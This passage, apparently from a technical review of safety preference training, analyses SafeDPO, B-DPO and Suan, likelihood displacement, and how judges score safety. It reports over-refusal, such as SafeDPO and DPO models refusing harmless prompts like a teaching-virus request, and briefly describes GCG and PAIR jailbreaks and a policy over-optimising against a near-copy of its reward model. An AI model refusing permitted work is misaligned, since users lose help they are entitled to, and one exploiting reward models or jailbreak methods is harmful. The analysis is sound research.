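An ordinary pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so even at the setting that worked best, a mixed pair counts about two quadrillion times as much. Clipping shrinks the gradient of the whole batch and leaves these proportions unchanged. If PKU-SafeRLHF-30K resembles the first round of Safe RLHF data, about 27% of the pairs left after dropping are mixed, and more than 99% of batches contain at least one. The ordinary pairs, which carry the helpfulness signal, would then have almost no influence until the mixed pairs reached a gap of nearly 30, which at β = 0.1 means log-ratios almost 300 apart. The code may cap the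 ratio, although the paper doesn't mention a cap.

Once $C$ is large, the starting weight depends on $C$ and λ only through $(1+\lambda)C$, and both sweeps go wrong when this product is 48. One possible cause is numerical overflow. Gradient clipping squares the gradient's entries to compute its norm, and in single precision the square overflows if an entry exceeds about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ in magnitude. The weights pass this threshold between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, but the match is only rough because the gradient also depends on β, the batch size and the network. Logging the gradient norms would show whether overflow is the cause. If it is, the apparent optimum at $C$ = 30 reflects numerical limits more than the right balance between safety and helpfulness, and it may not carry over to another generator or model.

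## Needless refusals and falling likelihoods: B-DPO and Suan

SafeDPO and BSO push the responses in mixed pairs apart much harder than plain DPO does. This may worsen two side effects of preference training. The preferred response can lose probability along with the rejected one, and the model can start to refuse harmless requests. B-DPO and Suan, two methods from 2026, change the loss to avoid this kind of overfitting.

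### How a preferred response loses probability

The DPO loss rewards only the gap between the two log-ratios, so it puts no floor under the winner. Suppose a dangerous prompt has three possible responses, and the training pair prefers a polite refusal to a curt one:

| Response | Role in the pair | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | Winner | 50% | 84.4% | 30% |
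| Curt refusal | Loser | 40% | 5.6% | 2% |
| Harmful answer | Not in the data | 10% | 10% | 68% |

Under the reference model, the polite refusal is 1.25 times as likely as the curt one. Both trained policies raise this ratio to about 15. At β = 0.1, they therefore have the same DPO loss, 0.58, down from 0.69 at the start. But policy B answers the dangerous request two times out of three. The KL penalty in RLHF would differ between the two policies, since their divergences from the reference model are 0.33 and 1.09.

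In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" to mean that the average log-probability of the winning responses falls even though training has reduced the loss. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the winner, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

To find out why training would produce something like policy B, they reduced the problem to one prompt and one-word answers. They trained three small models with DPO to prefer one word to another, using ten different prompts for each pair. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained probability. With opposites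 such as "Yes" and "No", the preferred word also lost probability, but mostly to variants of itself, such as "yes" in lower case.

This happens because of how a model scores its next word. It summarises the text so far as a vector, the hidden state, and each word's score is the dot product of the hidden state with that word's own vector. A DPO update moves the hidden state along the difference between the winner's vector and the loser's. In an invented example, the vectors are (2, 0) for the winner "No", (3, 1) for the loser "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, −1), so a step in this direction changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −4 and "Yes" by +2. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains twice as much on "No". The two negative words share most of their meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other leaves little that favours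 "No" itself. Training also adjusts the word vectors, which favours the winner, and displacement occurs when this effect is too small.

### Training on refusals that lowered the refusal rate

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two partly safe models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model identified the refusals, which were preferred over non-refusals. If both or neither response was a refusal, a general reward model chose the preferred one. The data did not reward helpfulness on other tasks.

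After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the data resembled the "No" and "Never" case. Breaking the ties at random made little difference, which rules out odd rankings by the reward model as the cause.

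This result complicates the advice to train on a model's own responses. As a model becomes safer, more of the pairs it writes contain two refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* avoids this problem by requiring one refusal and one unsafe answer per prompt.

To find the harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $S_w$ and $S_l$ be the sums of the model's hidden states over all positions in the winner and the loser. Then

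$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \|S_w\|^2.$$

The score is high when the loser's sum points in the same direction as the winner's and is at least as long. Longer responses have longer sums, so the researchers divided out response length before filtering. On two general preference datasets, the winners' probability fell more for subsets with higher CHES scores. Edit distance, an earlier suggestion for spotting such pairs, did not predict the falls.

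They then trained on only the 5% of SORRY-Bench pairs with the lowest scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding an ordinary SFT term on the winning responses also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Training on up to 15% of the pairs still prevented the drop, but training on larger shares did not.

The filter discards at least 85% of a dataset, which is a major drawback. Pairs with two refusals, or with two non-refusals, tended to have the highest scores, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. Using a simple safety label to select mixed pairs might therefore achieve much of the filter's effect without any analysis of hidden states. SafeDPO drops pairs with two unsafe responses but keeps those with two safe ones, so it removes only part of the risk.

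### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Earlier work on over-optimisation shows that a falling likelihood is not always a sign of trouble. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how training too hard against a learned reward model eventually makes responses worse, even as their scores rise. One might expect DPO to avoid this problem because it has no separate reward model to exploit.

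Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it does not. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries from the dataset. For all three losses, quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. With a small β, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other losses, and the 1-billion-parameter model was more prone to it than the larger models.

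The training loss did not predict the quality of DPO's summaries, and neither did the share of pairs that a model ranked correctly. Developers normally watch these two numbers during training, so quality can fall without either one showing it.

The winners' average log-probability fell throughout, including while quality was still improving. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give a reason to expect this. If the reference model has first learned to imitate the winning responses, the winners are roughly a sample from it, and their log-ratios $\rho_\theta(y_w)$ have the average

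$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_\theta(y_w)\big] \approx -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

which cannot be positive. Any movement away from the reference model must lower the average. What matters is where the probability goes, and a safety dataset is a bad place for it to go astray, because the alternative to a refusal is often a harmful answer.

Contradictory labels can also allow the likelihoods of both responses to fall. If one annotator prefers the first of two responses and another prefers the second, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy has changed both probabilities by the same factor relative to the reference model. A policy that almost never gives either response can reach this minimum as well as one that always gives one of the two.

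### SafeDPO's results on XSTest

XSTest measures the other side effect, over-refusal. It contains 250 harmless prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The harmless prompts use words that often appear in dangerous requests, as in a question about how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. A model that reacts to the word "kill" and ignores the rest of the sentence will wrongly refuse to answer.

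Kim and colleagues ran the test on SafeDPO and six other models, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. They counted partial refusals as well as full ones.

| Model | Over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts | Safe responses to 200 unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-Helpful | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO-Harmless | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86% |
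| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO gave no unsafe answers, but it refused 31 of the 250 harmless prompts. SACPO gave 28 unsafe answers and refused 6 harmless prompts. Switching from SACPO to SafeDPO removes 28 harmful answers and adds 25 needless refusals on this test. Which method is better depends on how often real users ask each kind of question. If nearly all requests are harmless, a 12% refusal rate on borderline wording may be the bigger problem.

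Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the strict constraint, which rules out every unsafe response. They suggest that this leads the trained model to refuse harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, whereas a limit on average cost leaves some room for risky responses.

### Strict constraint or strong training?

The constraint forbids unsafe responses, but it doesn't require needless refusals. An explanation of how to win a video game fight, for example, is safe. On a harmless prompt, the ideal policy favours the more helpful answers. If the safety labels are right, a policy could meet the strict constraint with an over-refusal rate of zero.

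The refusals must then come from how training on one set of prompts affects the model's behaviour on others. PKU-SafeRLHF-30K consists largely of questions that invite harmful answers. A model can satisfy every mixed pair in such data by learning to refuse anything that sounds dangerous, and the data contains few harmless prompts with alarming words to correct this habit. The stronger the training pressure, the further the habit is likely to spread.

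SafeDPO pushes hard, with a margin of 10 over three epochs. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a way to estimate how far the push can go. They treat the difference between the two log-ratios as a quantity that changes smoothly over time. With perfectly consistent labels, DPO increases it without limit, though ever more slowly. If a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, it settles at

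$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

because mislabelled pairs eventually pull back as hard as the rest push. At β = 0.1, an error rate of 10% gives a limit of about 22. IPO settles at a finite value with or without errors, because its squared loss has a fixed target.

Repeating the calculation for mixed pairs with SafeDPO's margin of 10 gives a log-ratio difference of about 121, more than five times the value without the margin. The proof that the margin leaves the optimum unchanged assumes that every safety label is correct, and with wrong labels the margin moves the optimum. The calculation also assumes that correct and mislabelled pairs act on one shared gap, which is only roughly true of a real network, so the direction of the change matters more than its exact size.

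DPO-Harmless supports the same explanation. Like SafeDPO, it makes the safe response win every mixed pair, but it has no margin, and it refused only 4% of the harmless prompts. However, it was much less safe, and it differs from SafeDPO in other ways, mainly in how it ranks two safe responses. Kim and colleagues also trained SafeDPO with a margin of zero and DPO-Harmless with a margin of 10. XSTest results for these two models would help to settle the question, but they are not reported. If over-refusal increased with the margin in both cases, a developer could reduce it by lowering the margin while keeping SafeDPO's treatment of the data.

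### B-DPO: unequal weights for the two responses

In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (March 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues look for overfitting within each preference pair. They argue that a model often "comprehends" one response better than the other, and that DPO then makes it memorise that response without learning why people preferred the winner.

They measure comprehension as the drop in the model's uncertainty about a response once it has the prompt:

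$$I(x,y) = H(y) - H(y|x).$$

Each $H$ is an entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token. The first is computed without the prompt and the second with it. The paper calls the difference mutual information. Standard mutual information is an average over all prompts and responses and is never negative, but this version describes one response and could be negative, which would make the weights below undefined.

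The score usually differed between the two responses in 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half with harmless prompts and half with unsafe ones. For unsafe prompts, the safe response tended to score higher, perhaps because refusals are formulaic. To test whether this imbalance is harmful, Zhao and colleagues split the data at the median difference and ran DPO on each half. The half with larger differences produced a wider gap between preferred and rejected responses during training, but a slightly less safe model. Mistral-7B trained on that half was 1.28 percentage points less safe on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and 4 points less safe on XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, a difference of 8 prompts.

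Balanced DPO (B-DPO) multiplies the winner's log-ratio by $\lambda_w$ and the loser's by $\lambda_l$:

$$\lambda_w = \frac{2\,I_l^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha}+I_l^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2\,I_w^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha}+I_l^{\alpha}}.$$

The response with the higher score gets the smaller weight, and α, set to 1.5, controls how far apart the weights are. If the winner's score is twice the loser's, the weights are 0.52 and 1.48. A further factor restores the pair's overall gradient weight to its value under plain DPO. For a pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 at β = 0.1, DPO raises the winner's likelihood and lowers the loser's with a strength of 0.38 each. B-DPO changes these strengths to 0.20 and 0.56.

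The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels only if both log-ratios have the same weight. With unequal weights, a multiple of it remains, so the B-DPO loss no longer follows from the RLHF objective.

They may also make likelihood displacement worse. On unsafe prompts the safe response usually has the higher score, so B-DPO weakens the part of the update that raises the safe response's likelihood and strengthens the part that lowers the unsafe one's. Zhao and colleagues do not report how the probabilities of the preferred responses changed.

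They trained three models for one epoch each and used another language model, Qwen3-14B, to judge the responses. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to StrongReject and to two kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). GCG adds a string of tokens found by automated search, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request up to 20 times.

| Model | Test | Before training | DPO | SafeDPO | B-DPO |
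|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | StrongReject | 80.51 | 84.03 | 86.50 | 92.01 |
| Qwen2-7B | GCG | 97.37 | 93.54 | 90.91 | 98.59 |
| Qwen2-7B | PAIR | 58.00 | 76.00 | 68.00 | 80.00 |
| Mistral-7B | StrongReject | 47.12 | 70.29 | 72.20 | 73.48 |
| Mistral-7B | GCG | 76.97 | 65.25 | 46.67 | 81.82 |
| Mistral-7B | PAIR | 32.00 | 72.00 | 78.00 | 80.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | StrongReject | 67.52 | 78.85 | 80.51 | 85.62 |
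| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 75.35 | 90.51 | 79.19 | 90.91 |
| Vicuna-7B | PAIR | 44.00 | 56.00 | 52.00 | 58.00 |

B-DPO came first in every row, and its scores on mathematics and factual questions stayed close to the original models' scores. The size of the lead is less certain. PAIR used 50 prompts, so a 2-point lead is a single prompt. B-DPO's largest lead on StrongReject was with Qwen2, and the researchers used that same model and test to choose α from five values. The GCG results on Mistral are more striking, because DPO and SafeDPO made that model easier to attack while B-DPO made it harder. But the GCG test started from only 25 samples.

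These results don't show whether B-DPO reduces needless refusals. Zhao and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest, where a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

### Suan: a margin with the opposite sign

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, from September 2026, address both side effects directly. They set aside the derivation from RLHF and design the gradient first, on the ground that real training stops long before it reaches any theoretical optimum. Their loss has two terms. The first rewards the ranking:

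$$\mathcal{L}_P = -\log\sigma\big(m + \tau\big), \qquad m = \log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x).$$

The second, which they multiply by β, penalises each response for moving away from the reference model in either direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}} \log\cosh\!\left(\tfrac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right).$$

SafeDPO subtracts its margin Δ inside the sigmoid to keep training the model against unsafe responses. Suan instead adds τ to limit further training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Adding τ raises the sigmoid's input for every pair, so the gradient shrinks sooner.

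The gradient weights differ greatly. The weights in the table apply when the reference model gives both responses equal probability, and they omit the factor β that multiplies the whole gradient in DPO and SafeDPO.

| Gap $m$ | DPO, β = 0.1 | SafeDPO, Δ = 10 | Suan, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.99995 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.9999 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.9997 | 0.0000000008 |

Suan differs from DPO mainly because it doesn't multiply the gap by β. A difference of 5 therefore counts as 5, whereas in DPO with β = 0.1 it would count as 0.5. The constant τ = 1 can reduce a weight by a factor of at most 2.7.

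The second term gives the loss a finite optimum. If the two log-probabilities could move independently, the loss at τ = 1 and β = 0.1 would reach this optimum when the odds of the winner against the loser had risen about 13-fold. Under SafeDPO, the push on a mixed pair is still at half strength when those odds have risen by a factor of $e^{100}$.

The second term also acts against likelihood displacement. Log-ratios of +2 and −3 for the winning and losing responses give the same DPO loss as −3 and −8, but Suan's penalty is 0.13 in the first case and 0.42 in the second. Cherednichenko and Klypa tracked the probabilities of winning responses while training Gemma-2 and found that they fell markedly under DPO and SafeDPO, a drop that Suan largely avoided.

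Leaving the reference model out of the first term makes Suan sensitive to response length. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so long responses have much lower values than short ones. If each token lowers the log-probability by about 1, a 20-token refusal scores about 80 higher than a 100-token harmful answer. Suan then gives that pair almost no weight, even if the model would in practice comply with some other long answer. DPO largely removes this effect by comparing each response's probability with its probability under the reference model.

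### Eight base models and four losses

Cherednichenko and Klypa compared Suan with DPO, IPO and SafeDPO on eight open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They took base versions with no earlier safety training, fine-tuned them on the Alpaca examples, and then did preference training on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. The averages below are calculated from the scores for each model in the appendix. Attack success is the share of malicious prompts that drew an unsafe answer, averaged over four test sets. Over-refusal was measured on 100 of XSTest's harmless prompts and on 1,320 hard prompts from OR-Bench, a much larger collection of harmless requests that look dangerous. A small judge model rated helpfulness on AlpacaEval from 1 to 5.

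| Method | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.30 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

Suan refused needlessly about as rarely as IPO and gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers. It was also the most helpful on average. But it gave nearly twice as many unsafe answers as DPO and more than three times as many as SafeDPO, so the paper's claim of "superior safety alignment" holds only if safety includes avoiding needless refusals.

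One OR-Bench prompt was a request for the steps to create a harmless virtual virus for teaching. The DPO model's reply described this as malicious and illegal, and the SafeDPO model's reply described it as impossible. Suan's model generated a seven-step plan that included testing on a virtual machine.

Plain DPO refused more harmless prompts here than SafeDPO did, even though plain DPO has no safety margin. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, DPO-Harmless refused only 4% of harmless prompts. The amount of over-refusal can therefore vary widely with how a model is trained to prefer safe responses. The two studies also used different models, judges and methods of constructing pairs, but the strict constraint does not easily explain the contrast. The strength of training is a more plausible explanation.

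Cherednichenko and Klypa trained small added matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), on compressed versions of the models. They used a high learning rate of 2e-4, 200 times the rate Kim and colleagues used for SafeDPO. LoRA normally needs a higher rate than ordinary training, but some of the SafeDPO models were clearly damaged. On Gemma-2, SafeDPO's helpfulness fell to 2.13, below the 2.81 of the untrained base model. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%, fell from 64% after SFT to 33%, which excessive caution alone would not cause. On Qwen-3, SafeDPO left both scores almost intact but still refused 16% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so damage doesn't explain all of the refusals.

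### Default baselines against a tuned method

The baselines ran at the default settings from their own publications, while Cherednichenko and Klypa chose Suan's settings by experimenting on Llama-3.1. They picked τ using AlpacaEval, XSTest and one of the four attack sets, and used all three again in the final comparison. The defaults for DPO and SafeDPO came from full training recipes with much lower learning rates, so they may work poorly with the recipe used here.

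The choice of τ probably gave Suan little unfair advantage. Over five values from 0.5 to 3, helpfulness ranged only from 4.51 to 4.60. One of these settings, with the same model, τ and β, scored 4.46 in the main results, so its two evaluations differ by more than the whole range. The choice of β and the shared learning rate may matter more.

IPO's results suggest how tuning the baselines might change the comparison. On Llama-3.1, its attack success rates were between 9.9% and 11.8%, close to Suan's 8.2% to 9.9%, and it refused fewer harmless prompts on both tests. On Falcon-3, with the same default setting, its attack success rates were between 26% and 37%. IPO trains towards a fixed gap, and the same gap evidently doesn't suit every model. A larger target might have made IPO much safer on the other seven models, though probably with more refusals.

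Cherednichenko and Klypa did vary β for DPO, SafeDPO and Suan on Llama-3.1, which makes that part of the comparison fairer. Suan was more helpful and refused fewer harmless prompts at every value they tried, and each increase in β kept it closer to the reference model. DPO collapsed at β = 0.01, producing text so poor that its attack success rate was meaningless. At that β, a pair whose log-ratios are 100 apart still has a gradient weight of 0.27, compared with 0.00005 at β = 0.1, so very little restrains the policy.

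The sweep did not vary SafeDPO's margin or the learning rate. A more informative test would adjust each method's strength until all of them had the same attack success rate, then compare how often they refuse harmless prompts.

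## The same models scored by different judges

Kim and colleagues scored one set of trained models using two pairs of reward and cost models, GPT-4, and human annotators. SafeDPO had the highest share of safe responses in all four evaluations, but the most helpful model differed in each: Safe RLHF under the version 1.0 models, DPO-Helpful under the unified models, SafeDPO under GPT-4, and the SFT model in the human study. The human study covered only the three models shown in the table.

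| Judge | Safe: SFT | Safe: Safe RLHF | Safe: SafeDPO | Helpful: SFT | Helpful: Safe RLHF | Helpful: SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 models | 45.25% | 91.25% | 96% | 0.19 | 10 | 1.35 |
| Unified models | 45.49% | 88.97% | 96.87% | 0 | 4.23 | 4.61 |
| GPT-4 | 53.01% | 96.62% | 100% | 4.25 | 7.68 | 8.14 |
| People | 43% | 93.2% | 94.3% | 86.8% | 49.7% | 49.9% |

The helpfulness scales differ, so scores can only be compared within a row. People judged answers to 100 questions, while the automated judges scored answers to about 800.

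### Safe RLHF under a near-copy of its own reward model

Under the version 1.0 models, Safe RLHF looks like the clear winner on helpfulness, with 10 against SafeDPO's 1.35. That scale gives 0 to the lowest-scoring model and 10 to the highest. Converting the version 1.0 scores to the unified scale's anchors, with SFT at 0 and DPO-Helpful at 10, makes the columns comparable:

| Model | Helpfulness, v1.0 | Helpfulness, unified | Harmlessness score, v1.0 | Harmlessness score, unified |
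|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.77 |
| DPO-Helpful | 10 | 10 | −3.53 | −2.23 |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 8.5 | 9.1 | −0.53 | −0.20 |
| DPO-Harmless | −0.4 | 0.5 | 3.96 | 3.14 |
| SafeDPO | 2.5 | 4.6 | 7.65 | 5.97 |
| Safe RLHF | 21.0 | 4.2 | 11.82 | 3.63 |

Safe RLHF loses 17 points of helpfulness when the judge changes, while no other model's score changes by more than about 2. For harmlessness, the version 1.0 score is about 1.3 times the unified score for SFT, DPO-Harmless and SafeDPO, which could reflect a different scale, but 3.3 times the unified score for Safe RLHF.

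Kim and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation. The version 1.0 reward model shares nearly all its training data, architecture and hyperparameters with the reward model that guided their Safe RLHF run, and the two cost models are also very similar. Networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so a policy that PPO has pushed towards answers one network overrates will also get inflated scores from the other. The DPO models were never trained against a scoring network, so they could not learn to exploit its errors.

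The explanation is convincing because only the model with this advantage changed much. But Kim and colleagues exaggerate when they call the unified models independent. Dai and colleagues trained those models on data from all three rounds, including the first, so Safe RLHF may keep some of its advantage when they score it. C-DPO and MoCAN also used version 1.0 models for both training and testing, but they probably gained less from the overlap because neither searches for high-scoring answers during training.

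Even under the version 1.0 models, the two safety metrics rank the methods differently. SafeDPO has the higher harmless ratio (96% against 91.25%), but Safe RLHF has the higher harmlessness score (11.82 against 7.65). This can happen because making a safe response even safer raises the score but not the ratio. If every unsafe response had a cost of +8, Safe RLHF's safe responses would need an average cost of about −13.7 to produce its score, and SafeDPO's about −8.3. Safe RLHF gives more than twice as many unsafe responses, but its score is higher because the cost model rates its safe responses as extremely safe.

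The harmless ratio is also less sensitive to over-optimisation, because lowering the cost of an already safe answer does not raise the ratio. It changed by less than 3 points for every model when Kim and colleagues switched judges.

### GPT-4 marks harmful answers as unhelpful

In the GPT-4 evaluation, the judge read one question and one answer, wrote a short analysis and gave a score. Harmlessness scores ran from 0 to 10 and covered 14 kinds of harm, and Kim and colleagues counted answers scoring above 5 as safe. Helpfulness scores ran from 1 to 10 and covered nine qualities, including accuracy, completeness and politeness, but not safety.

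GPT-4 and the unified cost model ranked the eight models in the same order on safety, except that Safe RLHF and SACPO, which were less than a point apart, swapped places. GPT-4 gave every model a harmless ratio 3 to 9 points higher than the cost model did.

The two judges scored helpfulness very differently. DPO-Helpful defines the top of the unified scale, but GPT-4 gave it 4.32, barely above the SFT model's 4.25. Across the eight models, the correlation between helpfulness scores and harmless ratios is 0.99 under GPT-4 and −0.39 under the unified models. GPT-4's helpfulness scores therefore add almost no information about how these models differ beyond what its harmless ratios provide.

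Individual answers show the same thing. DPO-Helpful's list of eight scams, which did exactly what the user asked, got a helpfulness score of 1, while SafeDPO's suggestion to start a business or sell things online got 8. The newer GPT-5.1 scored similarly on a question about why Asian people are smarter than others. It gave 8 to the answer that rejected the stereotype and 2 to the more detailed answer that tried to explain it, partly for accuracy. The 2 is reasonable even if helpfulness excludes safety, because an answer built on a false premise is a bad answer. That reason doesn't apply to the scam list, which has no false premise.

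The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the scores. Kim and colleagues used three prompt templates for the GPT-4 comparison with the SFT model: their own, one from Dai and colleagues and one from the developers of MoCAN. SafeDPO's helpfulness win rate exceeded Safe RLHF's by about 6 points under the first two and by 24 points under the third. One user wrote that he wanted to punch a sloppy colleague, and Safe RLHF's reply told him to talk to the colleague instead. This reply scored 10 for helpfulness under one template and 1 under another.

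Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare SafeDPO with each baseline only where both answers were safe, to separate helpfulness from safety. SafeDPO won 59.66% of these comparisons against Safe RLHF, 62.11% against DPO-Helpful and 82.29% against DPO-Harmless. When unsafe answers were included, it won 84.5% against DPO-Helpful, so safety accounted for a large part of that lead.

They conclude that the remaining lead reflects genuine helpfulness. The restriction makes this more plausible but doesn't prove it. Two answers can both pass a safety threshold while one is more cautious than the other, and GPT-5.1 may still score the more cautious one higher. DPO-Helpful answers safely less than half the time, so the restriction also removes most of the dangerous requests from the comparison with it.

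### What people called helpful

For the human study, Kim and colleagues took the last 100 questions of the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test set and generated two answers to each from the SFT model, Safe RLHF and SafeDPO. Five annotators who had passed a screening test labelled the answers for safety and helpfulness. They worked through the research platform Prolific for £9 an hour.

People found 86.8% of the SFT model's answers helpful, compared with 49.7% for Safe RLHF and 49.9% for SafeDPO. They also rated the SFT model by far the least safe, at 43%. The other two were within about a point of each other on safety, a gap too small to mean much with 100 questions.

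This result depends on the definition of helpfulness. Kim and colleagues told annotators that "helpfulness does not consider aspects of safety". For example, if a user wanted to abuse a pet without being noticed, annotators were to label tips for hiding the abuse as helpful and harmful, and advice on managing frustration as unhelpful and harmless. Under this rule, a safe model scores lower on helpfulness whenever the only way to do what the user asks is to cause harm.

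The original dataset's written definition of helpfulness also excluded harm, but its annotators often marked the constructive reply as more helpful. Dai and colleagues noticed early on that crowdworkers struggled to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The reward models were trained on the annotators' choices. Safety affects GPT-4's helpfulness judgements even more, whereas Kim and colleagues explicitly told their annotators not to consider safety when judging helpfulness.

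A yes-or-no label also doesn't capture differences in quality. The SFT model is the least helpful of the eight on the unified scale, although it usually does what the user asks. A short, clumsy answer that addresses the request gets the same "helpful" label as an excellent one, while a reward model can give them different scores. Including DPO-Helpful in the human study would have helped to separate this effect from the difference in definitions.

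Safety training is meant to produce answers that are both safe and helpful, but the paper reports the human safety and helpfulness rates only separately. These rates still limit the share of answers that can be both. If 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers are safe and 49.9% are helpful, between 44.2% and 49.9% must be both. The same calculation gives 42.9% to 49.7% for Safe RLHF and 29.8% to 43% for the SFT model. The SFT model therefore probably has the smallest share of answers that are both safe and helpful, even though people rated it the most helpful. Reporting the share of answers that received both labels would have been more useful than reporting either rate alone.

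### Correcting a harmless ratio for the judge's errors

When a judge makes mistakes, the share of responses that it classifies as safe differs from the true share. The size of the difference depends on two error rates. Let $q_1$ be the judge's sensitivity, the chance that it classifies a safe response as safe, and $q_0$ its specificity, the chance that it classifies an unsafe response as unsafe. If the true share of safe responses is $t$, the observed share is on average

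$$p = q_1\,t + (1-q_0)(1-t).$$

The first term counts safe responses that the judge gets right, and the second counts unsafe ones that slip through. Solving for $t$ gives the standard correction,

$$t = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval.

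When a judge's error rates are fixed, its mistakes lower high safety rates and raise low ones. If $q_1$ and $q_0$ were both 85.83%, the accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured for the unified cost model's safety classifications, a model that is truly 95% safe would score 82%, and one that is 45% safe would score 46%. The measured gap would be 36 points instead of 50.

SafeDPO's observed harmless ratio of about 97% doesn't fit this picture. The correction gives

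$$t = \frac{0.97 + 0.8583 - 1}{0.8583 + 0.8583 - 1} = \frac{0.8283}{0.7166} \approx 1.16,$$

so 116% of SafeDPO's responses would be safe, which is impossible. The formula also gives an impossible 104% for Safe RLHF, but believable values for the less safe models, such as 44% for SFT and 86% for DPO-Harmless.

The cost model's errors on SafeDPO's responses must therefore differ from those assumed here. Dai and colleagues published only the overall accuracy, so $q_1$ and $q_0$ were assumed to be equal, which may be part of the problem. If half of their test responses were safe, a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 74% would give about the same accuracy and a corrected rate of 99%. SafeDPO's refusals are probably also easier to classify than the borderline answers in the preference data. In either case, an accuracy figure from the preference data can't correct the harmless ratio of a newly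 trained model.

Software could hide this warning by cutting off values above 100%. Lee and colleagues limit their confidence interval to between 0% and 100%, which is sensible when a value strays slightly outside that range. Here, however, doing so could turn an impossible 116% into a reassuring 100%, so anyone who uses the correction should check the value before cutting it off.

An observed rate of 97% is compatible with quite different levels of safety:

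| Sensitivity $q_1$ | Specificity $q_0$ | True share of unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 60% | 3.4% |
| 99.9% | 40% | 7.3% |

People judged 5.7% of SafeDPO's answers unsafe. If that rate held for the whole test set, the cost model would be classifying at least 47% of SafeDPO's unsafe answers as safe. This estimate is rough because the human study used fewer questions, but it shows why specificity matters so much for a model that is mostly safe.

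The perfect score GPT-4 gave SafeDPO has the same weakness. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines an automated judge for customer-transaction agents, argues that when a judge finds no failures, this sets no upper limit on the true failure rate without separate human data. Zero failures among about 800 answers would be strong evidence if we knew that GPT-4 catches most unsafe answers of the kind SafeDPO gives, but Kim and colleagues did not measure how many it catches.

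### Error rates that change from model to model

Lee and colleagues' correction works even if the share of safe responses differs between the human-labelled data and the test data, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This makes it attractive to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model.

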